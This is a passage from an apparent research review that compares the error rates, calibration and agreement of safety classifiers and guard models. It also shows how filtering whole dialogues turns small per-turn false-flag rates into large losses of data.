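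*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured false flags and misses separately. It used about 200 texts from each of seven existing safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, and every model chose whether to flag each text. Hu tested six general-purpose open models, all fairly small and now rather old, along with four guard models and a few others as reference points.

| Model | Kind | False-flag rate | Miss rate |
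|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Mistral-7B | General | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | General | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | General | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General (reference) | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| Aegis 7B | Guard | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | Guard | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard | 4.8% | 34.5% |
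| ShieldGemma 9B | Guard | 3.8% | 50.2% |

The guards' figures leave out one benchmark, on everyday moral judgements, which their policies don't cover. On the remaining six, the general open models averaged a false-flag rate of 32.9% and a miss rate of 18.2%. All four guards had lower false-flag rates than that average, but Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma had much higher miss rates. WildGuard looks best overall, but both it and Aegis were trained on data that overlaps with one of the benchmarks.

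Two of the seven benchmarks resemble the material in a conversation dataset. BeaverTails contains prompts paired with replies, and ToxiChat (a different dataset from ToxicChat) contains Reddit dialogues. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly flagged 30% of the harmless pairs in BeaverTails and missed 18% of the harmful ones, but both rates were 6% on ToxiChat. A filter's error rate on one kind of dialogue may therefore be a poor guide to its error rate on another.

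Error rates also depend on the wording of the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters A and B that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", Llama-3.1-8B's false-flag rate fell from 97% to 33% on XSTest, which mixes dangerous prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous. On the moral-judgement set, the swap cut the share of immoral actions that OLMo-2-7B missed from 80% to 2%, but raised its false-flag rate from 3% to 73%. I would not treat the table's figures for general models as fixed properties of those models, since such a small change in the prompt can reverse them.

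Many filters also give a score, and a developer who sets a threshold tends to treat it as a probability. Calibration measures whether it deserves that: when a well-calibrated filter is 90% confident, nine in ten of its verdicts are correct. Hu sorted the verdicts into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k\right|$$

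Here $n$ is the total number of verdicts, $n_k$ is the number in bin $k$, $\text{acc}_k$ is the share of those that are correct, and $\text{conf}_k$ is their average confidence. All six general open models were overconfident, with calibration errors from 0.126 to 0.368. The guard models had lower errors on average, from 0.076 to 0.178.

A simple repair is temperature scaling. It divides the model's log-odds $z$ for "flag" by a constant $T$, fitted on labelled examples, before turning them into a score:

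$$s' = \sigma(z/T)$$

The fitted values of $T$ ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. With $T = 9$, a raw score of 0.99 becomes about 0.62. Dividing $z$ by $T$ cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but it changed no verdict at a threshold of 0.5, because $z/T$ always has the same sign as $z$. It also leaves the ranking of the texts unchanged, so it can't help a filter tell harmful texts from harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B had nearly the lowest calibration error of the six models and still missed more than half of the harmful texts.

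Which error profile is preferable depends on how common harm is and how much each error costs. Hu's cost formula, in the symbols used earlier for base rate $b$, recall $R$ and false-flag rate $f$, is

$$C = (1-b)f + b\lambda(1-R)$$

where $\lambda$ is the cost of one miss relative to one false flag. A filter that never flags anything costs $b\lambda$, so filtering is worthwhile only if

$$\lambda > \frac{(1-b)f}{bR}$$

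If 2% of the texts are harmful, using Llama Guard 3 is better than using no filter only if a miss is at least 3.6 times as bad as a false flag. The ratio is 7.2 for WildGuard and about 10 for Qwen2.5-32B. These ratios would probably be lower for ordinary dialogue, because many of Hu's harmless texts resemble harmful ones.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, also found that the 19 filters they tested tended to miss harmful content more than they wrongly flagged harmless content. They used language models to write more than 100,000 harmful and harmless examples based on the published rules of companies, regulators and professional bodies. On the social media examples, precision averaged 0.70 and recall 0.48. OpenAI's omni-moderation model caught 14% to 18% of the harmful social media examples and about 5% of those in the legal domain. Newer versions of Llama Guard didn't improve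 on everything: average F1 on rules from Instagram rose from 0.29 for the first version to 0.61 for the fourth, but on hate speech the fourth scored slightly below the third.

### Counselling transcripts

Counselling is difficult for harm filters because clients often need to talk about self-harm, abuse or anger. For *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from SODA's, ran three filters over 258 transcripts of counselling between people. An earlier project had rated 154 of the transcripts as high quality and 104 as low quality. The low ratings were mostly for counsellors giving orders or potentially harmful advice.

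Two of the researchers labelled the transcripts using OpenAI's harm categories. Both labelled the first 25, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, then discussed their criteria and divided up the rest. Each filter judged every transcript five times, and the majority verdict counted. The team also trained its own filter, based on the open model Mistral-7B, to recognise harmful or dismissive replies from a counsellor.

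| Filter | Share flagged | Recall | Balanced accuracy | Implied false-flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 2% | 0.09 | 0.53 | 3% |
| ShieldGemma | 1% | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28% | 0.34 | 0.51 | 33% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | not given | 0.51 | 0.58 | 35% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless texts that the filter lets through, so random guessing scores 0.5. The last column is calculated from balanced accuracy and recall.

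Kim and colleagues found that OpenAI's model and ShieldGemma flagged almost nothing and missed over 90% of the harm. For these two filters, this was a bigger problem than the one the researchers were initially concerned about, which was blocking the sensitive subjects therapy depends on. Llama Guard flagged a lot, but it flagged harmless text almost as often as harmful text, so its flags did very little to distinguish the two.

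About 90% of Llama Guard's flags fell into a single category, "Specialized Advice", which covers financial, medical and legal advice. Counsellors often make suggestions, so these flags followed the filter's policy. If those transcripts broke no other rule, dropping the category would reduce the share flagged from 28% to about 3%, close to OpenAI's figure. A developer who ran the filter with its standard categories would lose more than a quarter of the transcripts, mainly because they contain advice.

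The recall figures should be read with some caution. The flag rates are for whole transcripts, while the recall table is for "toxic therapist responses". The two can't cover the same texts, because Llama Guard couldn't have flagged only 28% overall if it flagged 34% of the harmful texts and 33% of the harmless ones. The number of harmful examples may be very small, since three of the four recall values match 1, 12 and 18 out of 35. A dismissive reply can also be bad counselling without violating any of OpenAI's categories, so some of the misses may reflect a difference in definitions.

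### Missing context

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 68 conversations in which a chatbot misbehaved, selected from a review of more than 700 reported incidents. It also includes a harmless copy of each conversation, for which GPT-4o rewrote the chatbot's side and people edited the drafts. In one of the original conversations, a user asked Microsoft's chatbot Tay whether the Holocaust happened, and Tay replied that "it was made up". A filter that reads only the reply lacks the context to identify it as Holocaust denial.

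They tested ten filters and three general models. The table shows seven of the filters and all three models.

| Filter or model | Text it reads at once | Harmful conversations flagged | Corrected conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | One message | 7 of 68 (10%) | 0 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | One message | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | One message | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
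| LLM Guard | One message | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| ShieldGemma | End of the conversation | 24 (35%) | 12 (18%) |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | End of the conversation | 29 (43%) | 12 (18%) |
| Granite Guardian | End of the conversation | 34 (50%) | 17 (25%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Whole conversation | 51 (75%) | 2 (3%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Whole conversation | 60 (88%) | 3 (4%) |
| GPT-4o | Whole conversation | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |

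The percentages in the last column are shares of the 68 corrected conversations. The paper's "FPR" figures differ because they use the filter's total number of flags as the denominator.

The models that read whole conversations caught at least three quarters of the harmful ones and raised few false flags. Besides context, they had the advantage of instructions listing the ten kinds of misbehaviour that Le Jeune and colleagues had identified in these same incidents, while the filters applied their own policies. More than a third of the incidents involved false information, which most harm filters don't check for. In one, Meta's BlenderBot called a Dutch politician a terrorist. A filter that had no information about her couldn't detect that error even if it read the whole conversation.

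The test was also lenient about false flags. For filters that read single messages, the team checked both speakers' messages in the harmful conversations but only the chatbot's in the corrected ones. A developer who screens every message, as the LMSYS team did, would also get flags on users' messages in harmless conversations. The collection has only 68 pairs, and Le Jeune and colleagues advise against using it as a quantitative benchmark.

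Some better-controlled evidence suggests that context helps. Kang and colleagues wrote some of their examples as single requests or statements and others as conversations in which the user's intention emerges gradually. They compared the two formats on computer code and cybersecurity, leaving out five filters that did very badly. Of the remaining 14 filters, 12 had a higher F1 score on conversations than on single requests or statements about code, and 13 did for cybersecurity. The average gain was more than 5%. The conversations were machine-written and designed to reveal a harmful purpose, so the gain could be smaller in real chats, where a harmful turn may be surrounded by many unrelated ones.

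### Pasted text

A filter may treat text that a user pastes into a chatbot as the user's own words. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, encountered this problem when they searched for hostility towards the assistant in the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M. Their filter searched 1.5 million user turns for word patterns in eight categories. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged a sample of the flags, accepting a flag only if the user was speaking in their own voice and addressing the assistant.

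By that standard, 82% of the jailbreak flags were correct, but only 30% of the insult flags and 12% of the profanity flags were. Only one of the 76 identity-hate flags was correct. The wrongly flagged text included quotations, fiction, role-play scripts, code and translation requests. The phrase "yes or no" in an ordinary classification task matched a pattern for aggressive demands.

The filter already had a rule to reduce such errors. In messages longer than 800 characters, it ignored most matches between the first 400 and last 200 characters, where pasted material is more likely to be. Without this rule, it would have raised about 30% more flags for profanity and 33% more for insults and threats.

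These precision figures are for a word-pattern filter and a narrow target, abuse of the assistant. A violent passage from a novel is a false flag for that target, but perhaps a correct one for someone removing all graphic violence. The figures don't measure how often OpenAI's moderation model wrongly flags such passages.

Zeng and colleagues also checked 29 user turns that neither their filter nor OpenAI's had flagged, and found mistreatment in four (14%, with a 95% interval of 5.5% to 30.6%). The two filters together had flagged only 5% of all user turns, so even at the low end of that interval, they would have missed more turns than they flagged. However, the 29 turns came from only a few places in the dataset and may not represent the rest.

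### Thresholds set on other data

A threshold that works on one dataset can fail badly on another. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, built a filter for harm that develops over several turns. They set its threshold to catch 90% of harmful machine-written conversations, then tested it on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users, after removing sessions that contained unsafe keywords. One version flagged 80% of the remaining, harmless sessions, and another flagged all of them.

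Mishra and colleagues then reset the thresholds using 1,000 ShareGPT sessions. The first version now flagged at most 5% of them and the second flagged none. Raising the second version's threshold from 0.476 to 0.492 changed the verdict on every session, because its scores for ordinary chats lay in a narrow band just above the old threshold. The improved rates are somewhat optimistic, because they measured them on the same sessions they had used to choose the thresholds.

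SODA's threshold of 0.5 for Rewire raises the same issue, since it could be too strict or too lenient for machine-written small talk. A developer could check the threshold by labelling a random sample of their own dialogues, including some that the filter didn't flag.

### Errors in the labels

Some apparent errors are mistakes in the reference labels. Hu had two language models relabel 150 of the Safety-Flag texts without seeing the original labels. Both models largely agreed with the original labels overall (Cohen's kappa of 0.89 and 0.87). They agreed less on the 25 texts from Aegis (0.68 and 0.61), although they agreed with each other at 0.91. Either the Aegis labels contain more mistakes, or both models interpreted the Aegis labelling rules differently from the original labellers.

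The HaloGuard team reviewed 1,420 cases in which its filter had disagreed with a benchmark's label, comparing each with the filter's written policy. Reviewers could decide that the filter was wrong, that the label was wrong, or that the case was too ambiguous to settle. The team changed its scores only where reviewers decided that the label was wrong.

After this correction, the miss rate of the smaller HaloGuard model fell from 9.5% to 3.1%. About two thirds of its apparent misses disappeared, but 97% of its false flags remained. Bad labels therefore seem to explain many of the misses in this test but very few of the false flags.

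The corrected miss rate is probably too low, although *HaloGuard 1.0* calls the correction conservative because ambiguous cases still count as errors. The team reviewed only cases where the filter and the benchmark disagreed, so if both wrongly labelled a harmful prompt as harmless, nobody looked at it again. The team also judged the labels by the same policy that had guided the filter's training. A prompt the policy permits could therefore change from a miss to a correct pass even if the benchmark's makers would still call it harmful.

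## Do different filters flag the same text?

Two filters can flag similar amounts of text but disagree about which text is harmful. The choice of filter then affects which text is removed, and error rates measured separately for each filter don't show how much the removed text differs.

### Two filters on a million conversations

In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation model over about a million conversations between users and ChatGPT models on a free website. They count a user's message and the reply as one turn but report flags for messages and replies separately.

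| | Detoxify | OpenAI's model | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User messages | 8.12% | 6.05% | 10.46% | 3.73% |
| Chatbot replies | 3.91% | 5.18% | 6.58% | 2.50% |

Detoxify and OpenAI's model agreed on only 36% of the user messages that at least one of them flagged (3.73 out of 10.46). OpenAI's model did not flag 54% of the messages that Detoxify flagged, and Detoxify did not flag 38% of those that OpenAI's model flagged. Neither filter was consistently stricter, since Detoxify flagged more user messages and OpenAI's model flagged more replies.

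Counted over all user messages, the agreement looks much better. The filters gave the same verdict on 93.3% of them, 3.73% with two flags and 89.54% with none. But most messages get no flag, so two filters that handed out flags at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gives the formula as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

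where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With flag rates of 8.12% and 6.05%,

$$p_e = 0.0812 \times 0.0605 + 0.9188 \times 0.9395 \approx 0.868$$

$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.933 - 0.868}{1 - 0.868} \approx 0.49$$

The filters therefore achieve about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. For chatbot replies, kappa is about 0.53. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) quotes a common scale on which values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate". The difference in flag rates explains only a small part of the gap from perfect agreement. If Detoxify had flagged every user message that OpenAI's model flagged, kappa would have been 0.84.

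Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one verdict is much more common than the other, as *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* warns. Gwet's AC1, an alternative used in the same paper, is less sensitive to this imbalance. It is about 0.92 for WildChat's user messages, mostly because both filters left nine in ten of them unflagged. For a developer deciding what to delete, the 36% overlap is more informative than either coefficient.

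Zhao and colleagues checked examples that only one filter had flagged and found that most were toxic. They conclude that using several filters can catch more harmful text. The evidence is thin, because they don't report how many examples they checked or what share were toxic. Single-filter flags cover 6.7% of the user messages. Even if 70% of those flags were correct, about 53,000 of the 2.6 million user messages in the public release would be wrongly flagged.

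Detoxify's high flag rate may partly come from its threshold, which the team set at 0.1 after initial experiments. A higher threshold would have produced fewer flags, but the two filters would still have disagreed, because OpenAI's model flagged 2.3% of user messages that Detoxify had passed even at 0.1. Raising the threshold could only have increased the number of such messages.

The choice of filter can also change which chatbot looks worst. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used the same two filters, with the same Detoxify threshold, on conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly. Detoxify flagged 6.4% of Claude's replies and 3.7% of Grok's, but OpenAI's model flagged 3.1% of Claude's and 6.3% of Grok's. The Claude figures are less certain because the dataset has only 946 Claude conversations. Across all five chatbots, Detoxify again flagged more user turns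 than OpenAI's model (4.1% against 2.9%) but fewer replies (1.6% against 3.2%).

### Four filters on ShareTrawl

ShareTrawl extends the ShareChat collection to nine chatbot services. Its documentation, *sharetrawl*, last updated in September 2026, describes 244,484 publicly shared conversations and reports how four systems scored individual turns.

| System | Flags a turn when | Turns scored | Share flagged |
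|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Toxicity is at least 0.5 | 1,985,426 | 1.69% |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation model | The model's own flag is set | 1,426,296 | 2.79% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, then Claude Opus 4.8 | The final verdict is a flag | 2,451,844 | 2.98% |
| Llama Guard 3, one-billion-parameter version | Probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.9 | 1,985,426 | 4.80% |

The documentation doesn't report how often the systems flagged the same turns, but the totals limit how often they could have. Llama Guard flagged 95,373 turns and Detoxify 33,645, apparently out of the same set, so Llama Guard flagged at least 61,728 turns that Detoxify didn't. The overlap is at most about 35% of the turns that either one flagged, and kappa is at most about 0.51.

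OpenAI's 2.79% isn't directly comparable with the other rates because it covers only the 57% of turns scored so far. The scoring followed the order of the files, so these turns come mainly from the platforms whose files came first. In a separate labelling of whole conversations, the share flagged varied widely by platform, from 2.3% for Perplexity to 10.4% for Grok.

That separate labelling had two stages. A cheap model, GLM-5.3-flash, first scored each conversation, and those scoring at least 5 went on to Claude Opus 4.8. Opus gave each of these a score from 0 to 100 and a list of harm categories, and a score of 50 or more counted as a flag. Both models read the full text, split into windows of 40,000 characters where necessary, and the strongest verdict on any window applied to the whole conversation. This process flagged 14,998 of 243,997 conversations (6.15%).

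The two stages save money because the expensive model never reads the 151,783 conversations that the cheap one rejected, but the cheap model may reject something harmful. The maintainer had Opus score 2,000 of the rejected conversations, and it flagged one. That suggests about 76 missed flags among all the rejected conversations, or 429 at the upper end of the 95% interval. The first stage therefore missed about 0.5% of the conversations that Opus would have flagged, and probably no more than 2.8%.

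This shows that the cheap model is a good stand-in for Opus when deciding which conversations to skip, but it doesn't test Opus itself. If Opus misses some kind of harm, it would miss it in the 2,000 rejected conversations too. According to the documentation, models made all the harm labels and no person annotated them.

### Why the verdicts differ

Different filters cover different harms. Detoxify scores insults, obscenity, threats, identity attacks and sexually explicit text but, unlike OpenAI's model, has no category for self-harm. *DynaGuard* (2025) reproduces Llama Guard's list, which also covers defamation, elections, intellectual property and "Specialized Advice", the category that caused most of Llama Guard's flags on counselling transcripts. Differences between such lists may also explain why Stranisci and colleagues found a kappa of 0.60 between two guard models but only 0.30 and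 0.34 between each of them and Llama Guard.

A filter's list of categories affects what kind of harm a dataset seems to contain. In WildChat, 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's model flagged were sexual. In ShareTrawl, Opus marked 12,564 of the 14,998 flagged conversations as misinformation and only 1,921 as sexual. The datasets come from different people and platforms, so they would probably differ under any filter. But Detoxify and OpenAI's model have no misinformation category, so a developer using only those two would get no count of misinformation, the most common harm that Opus found.

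Scores from different filters also don't share a scale. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, assembled 958,500 hateful sentences from templates and gave them to seven moderation systems and language models. Mistral's moderation service gave an average score of 0.943, and Perspective gave 0.514. The middle half of the scores spanned 0.014 for Mistral and 0.747 for OpenAI's moderation model. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the verdicts that OpenAI's model flags text at about 0.40 and Mistral's at 0.629. A developer who used one threshold for every system would therefore apply a different standard with each.

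Filters respond to different features of a text depending on their training data. Fasching and Lelkes also tested sentences that praised a group but named it with a slur. For the anti-Black slurs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores from 0.855 to 0.998 and OpenAI's moderation model gave 0.018 to 0.142. A slur seems to be enough for Claude to rate a sentence as hateful, while the friendly wording seems to outweigh it in OpenAI's model. Template sentences are simpler than real messages, so the size of these gaps may not carry over to a conversation dataset. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* reports that adding 69,000 synthetic examples to the training data of an earlier version of its model raised the area under the precision–recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

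How much text a filter reads also matters, as the earlier tests on whole conversations suggested. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of its input, a limit that its documentation doesn't mention. The average chatbot reply in WildChat is 441 tokens, which in English is usually well over 1,000 characters. Abuse in the second half of such a reply would not affect its score.

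### Removing what either filter flags, or what both flag

A developer with two filters has to decide what to do when they disagree. These are the options for the 2.6 million user messages in WildChat's public release, counting only the flagged messages themselves:

| Rule | Share removed | Messages removed |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify flags it | 8.12% | 214,000 |
| OpenAI's model flags it | 6.05% | 160,000 |
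| Either filter flags it | 10.46% | 276,000 |
| Both filters flag it | 3.73% | 98,000 |

With the same filters and thresholds, the "either" rule removes nearly three times as many messages as the "both" rule. If most of the 178,000 messages with a single flag are toxic, as the manual check suggests, the "both" rule would leave at least 89,000 toxic messages in the data. The "either" rule would remove them, but it would also remove more non-toxic messages.

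Even the "either" rule misses some harmful text, and the overlap between the filters gives a rough estimate of how much. OpenAI's model flagged 46% of the messages that Detoxify flagged. If all flags were correct and each filter's misses were independent of the other's, OpenAI's model would catch 46% of all toxic messages. It flagged 6.05% of user messages, so about 13.2% would be toxic. The two filters together flagged 10.46%, so they would have missed roughly a fifth of the toxic messages. Both assumptions are doubtful. False flags make the estimate too high, while harms that both filters tend to miss make it too low.

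Combining filters is most useful when they make different mistakes. Detoxify was trained on comments Jigsaw published for three public competitions, so pairing it with another classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments would probably add less than pairing it with a guard model. But under the "either" rule, adding a guard model also means filtering for every category in its policy, including categories such as Llama Guard's "Specialized Advice".

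The totals for Detoxify and Llama Guard on ShareTrawl give only a range for how much each rule would remove. The "either" rule would remove between 4.8% and 6.5% of turns, and the "both" rule between none and 1.7%. Comparing the rules requires each filter's verdict on each turn, so publishing only a combined label leaves later users without the information they need to choose a different rule.

### One filter at different dates

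The same filter can classify the same text differently after its maker changes the model. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, tested this with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 web sentences, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Perspective had originally scored the set before September 2020. When the team rescored it with Perspective in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way. A developer who removed prompts at a threshold of 0.5 would have removed about half as many with the 2023 scores as with the original ones.

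The newer scores may well be better, since language changes and the older model may have flagged too much. But users often couldn't tell which model had produced a score, and Pozzobon and colleagues found large changes that no announcement explained. HELM, a benchmark that compared the toxicity of 37 language models, had been running for only about six months when they rescored its stored outputs, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place on exactly the same outputs.

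OpenAI has also replaced its filter since the WildChat paper. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes the new model, omni-moderation, which builds on GPT-4o and has recalibrated scores. Running it on the WildChat messages could give a different flag rate and a different overlap with Detoxify.

Researchers' reliance on such a service is best documented for Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Eighteen were critiques. Of the rest, 83 used Perspective as a baseline for other classifiers, 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 to filter training data and 61 to evaluate language models. Hartmann and colleagues also report that Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a list of changes or letting users stay on an older version.

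They also describe how Perspective came to be used at every stage of building a language model. Researchers used its scores as training labels for new classifiers, then tested those classifiers against Perspective. Developers used it to remove text from pretraining data, then to measure how toxic the resulting models were. Among the projects described earlier, *Data, Data Everywhere* also used Perspective to test its classifier, and *ToxicChat* used it to label harmless messages.

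If a developer uses Perspective both to filter training data and to score the model's output, the test can't reveal the filter's own mistakes. Perspective tends to flag counterspeech, or replies that argue against hateful remarks. If a developer deletes those replies from the training data, the model may learn to write fewer of them. Perspective would then flag less of the model's output, and the developer would see a lower toxicity score even though the filter had removed useful replies. Human labels, or a filter trained on different data, could expose the mistake. Hartmann and colleagues base this argument on a literature review and ran no new experiment, so they don't estimate how much the repeated use of Perspective has distorted results.

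### When the filter is no longer available

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will stop working after December 31, 2026, and that users who need to move to another tool will get no direct help. It attributes the decision to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone service of this kind.

Pozzobon and colleagues advised researchers to record the date of every score and to rescore old text before comparing it with new text. From January 2027, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to rescore text with Perspective. Researchers won't be able to get Perspective scores for new language models to compare with the old scores. They also won't be able to repeat the filtering of a corpus that Perspective cleaned, unless its builders kept the scores or the removed text. Results from different years that used different versions of Perspective will remain impossible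 to reconcile.

To save part of the record, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use the scores to study Perspective's biases or compare it with a new filter on the same text. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, so users have to obtain the original datasets, and some posts may no longer be available. It also can't be used to score new text. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions given to the people who labelled the training data.

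None of the likely replacements solves all these problems. Detoxify is open, so anyone can keep a copy, but it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity and covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. Guard models with public weights are also easy to preserve, if developers also keep the prompt containing the policy. OpenAI's service lists a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, so Hartmann and colleagues are too harsh when they criticise it for offering only a "latest" model that may change without notice. Developers who use the dated version can name the model behind each flag, but they can repeat the work only while OpenAI keeps that version available.

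## What is lost when one flagged turn removes a whole dialogue?

When one flagged turn removes the whole dialogue, as in SODA, a single false flag discards every turn. The loss therefore depends on the length of the dialogues as well as the filter's accuracy.

### How the loss grows with length

Suppose a filter scores each turn separately, wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless turns, and makes its mistakes independently. It passes one harmless turn with probability $1-f$ and all $n$ turns of a harmless dialogue with probability $(1-f)^n$. The developer therefore discards a harmless dialogue with probability

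$$P = 1-(1-f)^n$$

If a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless turns, removing every dialogue that contains a flagged turn discards about 1% of harmless two-turn dialogues, 3.9% of eight-turn dialogues and 9.5% of twenty-turn dialogues. When this share is small, it is roughly the number of turns times the false-flag rate.

In 100,000 harmless eight-turn dialogues, this filter would raise about 4,000 false flags in about 3,930 dialogues. The developer would lose about 31,400 turns, of which 27,400 had no flag. If dialogues vary in length, the share of turns lost is larger than the share of dialogues lost, because longer dialogues are more likely to contain a false flag. If half the dialogues had two turns and half had twenty, the developer would lose 5.3% of the dialogues but 8.8% of the turns.

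A false-flag rate of 0.5% per turn falls between the rates of two existing filters. OpenAI's older moderation model had an implied rate of about 0.2% on ToxicChat, which would remove 1.6% of harmless eight-turn dialogues. ShieldGemma's rate of 3.8% in Hu's test would remove 27%, though ordinary chat would probably trigger fewer mistakes than Hu's texts did.

Extra categories act like extra turns. If category $c$ has a false-flag rate of $f_c$ and all errors are independent,

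$$P = 1-\prod_c (1-f_c)^n$$

If a filter has thirteen categories and each wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless turns, together they would discard 27% of harmless eight-turn dialogues, while any one of them alone would discard 2.4%. Many users look only at the overall flag, which combines all the categories. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a test of hate-speech detection on German newspaper comments, counted comments as hate speech whenever OpenAI's overall flag was set, although the model also checked for self-harm, graphic violence and several other harms. A developer who filtered dialogues the same way could lose conversations because of categories they had no interest in.

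Adding a second filter increases the loss if a flag from either one is enough to remove a dialogue. Filters that wrongly flag 0.5% and 1% of harmless turns would discard 3.9% and 7.7% of harmless eight-turn dialogues on their own, and 11.4% together. If the developer requires both filters to agree, the loss is 0.04% when they must flag the same turn and 0.3% when they may flag different turns of the same dialogue.

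None of this applies directly to a filter that classifies a whole dialogue at once. Such a filter's errors may also increase with dialogue length, but only a test could show by how much.

### Do flags fall independently?

If flags gather in a few dialogues, the rule discards fewer dialogues than the formula predicts. LMSYS-Chat-1M offers a rough check. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation model on part of it, and the model flagged 3.08% of user messages and 4.12% of replies. The conversations average two exchanges, each a user message with its reply (the dataset's paper calls this one turn). Independent flags would hit

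$$1-(0.9692\times 0.9588)^2 \approx 14\%$$

of the conversations, but Zheng and colleagues found flags in only 5.4%. Variation in length can't explain the difference, since independence predicts 7.1% even if every conversation had a single exchange. The check is still weak. Zhao and colleagues used a random sample of only 1,000 examples, and the two teams may have used different versions of the model.

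ShareChat is better for this purpose because Yan and colleagues report flags for both messages and conversations in the same collection. OpenAI's model flagged 2.9% of user messages, 3.2% of replies and 9.4% of conversations. If flags were independent, 25% of conversations of the average length, 4.6 exchanges, would contain at least one. That prediction is too high because a few conversations with hundreds of exchanges raise the average, while the median conversation has only two.

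Comparing user messages with replies avoids the problem of conversation length. Each conversation has about as many replies as user messages, and the model flagged replies slightly more often. If flags were independent, more conversations would therefore have a flagged reply than a flagged user message, whatever their length. But Yan and colleagues found a flagged reply in 5.8% of conversations and a flagged user message in 6.8%. Assuming that the message and conversation figures cover the same data, the flagged replies must be clustered in particular conversations. On every platform, conversations with higher average scores for the user's messages also tended to have higher scores for the replies, with rank correlations from 0.45 to 0.63.

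But these figures include correct flags, and real harm clusters because someone who asks for a violent story often asks for the next chapter. The discard formula for harmless dialogues depends on whether false flags cluster. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, measured this in 1.25 million crowd-labelled news comments, using pairs in which raters had judged both the comment and its reply non-toxic. Filters were 1.75 to 4 times as likely to flag the reply if they had flagged the comment, depending on the classifier and its threshold. For a single human rater, judged against the others, the ratio was 1.43.

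When false flags are rare, the loss hardly changes even if a false flag on one turn makes another on the next turn four times as likely. At a rate of 0.5%, the chance of a false flag right after another would rise to about 2%. If each turn depends only on the one before it, the share of eight-turn dialogues lost would fall from 3.93% to 3.88%. It would fall to 2.2% only if the chance of a false flag right after another were about 50%.

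Clustering by subject has a greater effect on which dialogues are lost. Suppose the false-flag rate is 4.1% per turn in the tenth of harmless dialogues that deal with sensitive subjects and 0.1% in the rest. The average is still 0.5%, and the rule still discards 3.6% of eight-turn dialogues, but it discards 28% of the sensitive ones and only 0.8% of the others. A developer who saw only the overall figure would not know that the rule had removed over a quarter of the harmless dialogues on sensitive subjects.

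The formula also assumes that late turns are no riskier than early ones. Yue and Vance found that this assumption fails for Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, on news comments. Its false-flag rate rose by about one percentage point with each level of reply, mainly because deeper replies use "you" more often. Haiku flagged 12% of non-toxic comments without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. Changing "you" to "they" throughout a sample removed two thirds of Haiku's distortion of the trend. If the same pattern held for chatbots, long dialogues would be even more likely to be wrongly removed than the formula suggests, but the evidence is mixed. In a set of human–chatbot dialogues, a second-person word did not raise Haiku's false-flag rate overall, but three or more did.

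### How a small group difference becomes a large one

Whole-dialogue removal also widens any gap in how often a filter wrongly flags different groups. The rates in this table are invented, 1% per turn for one group's harmless dialogues and 2% for another's:

| Turns in the dialogue | Discarded at 1% per turn | Discarded at 2% per turn | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
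| 2 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.3% | 8.7 |
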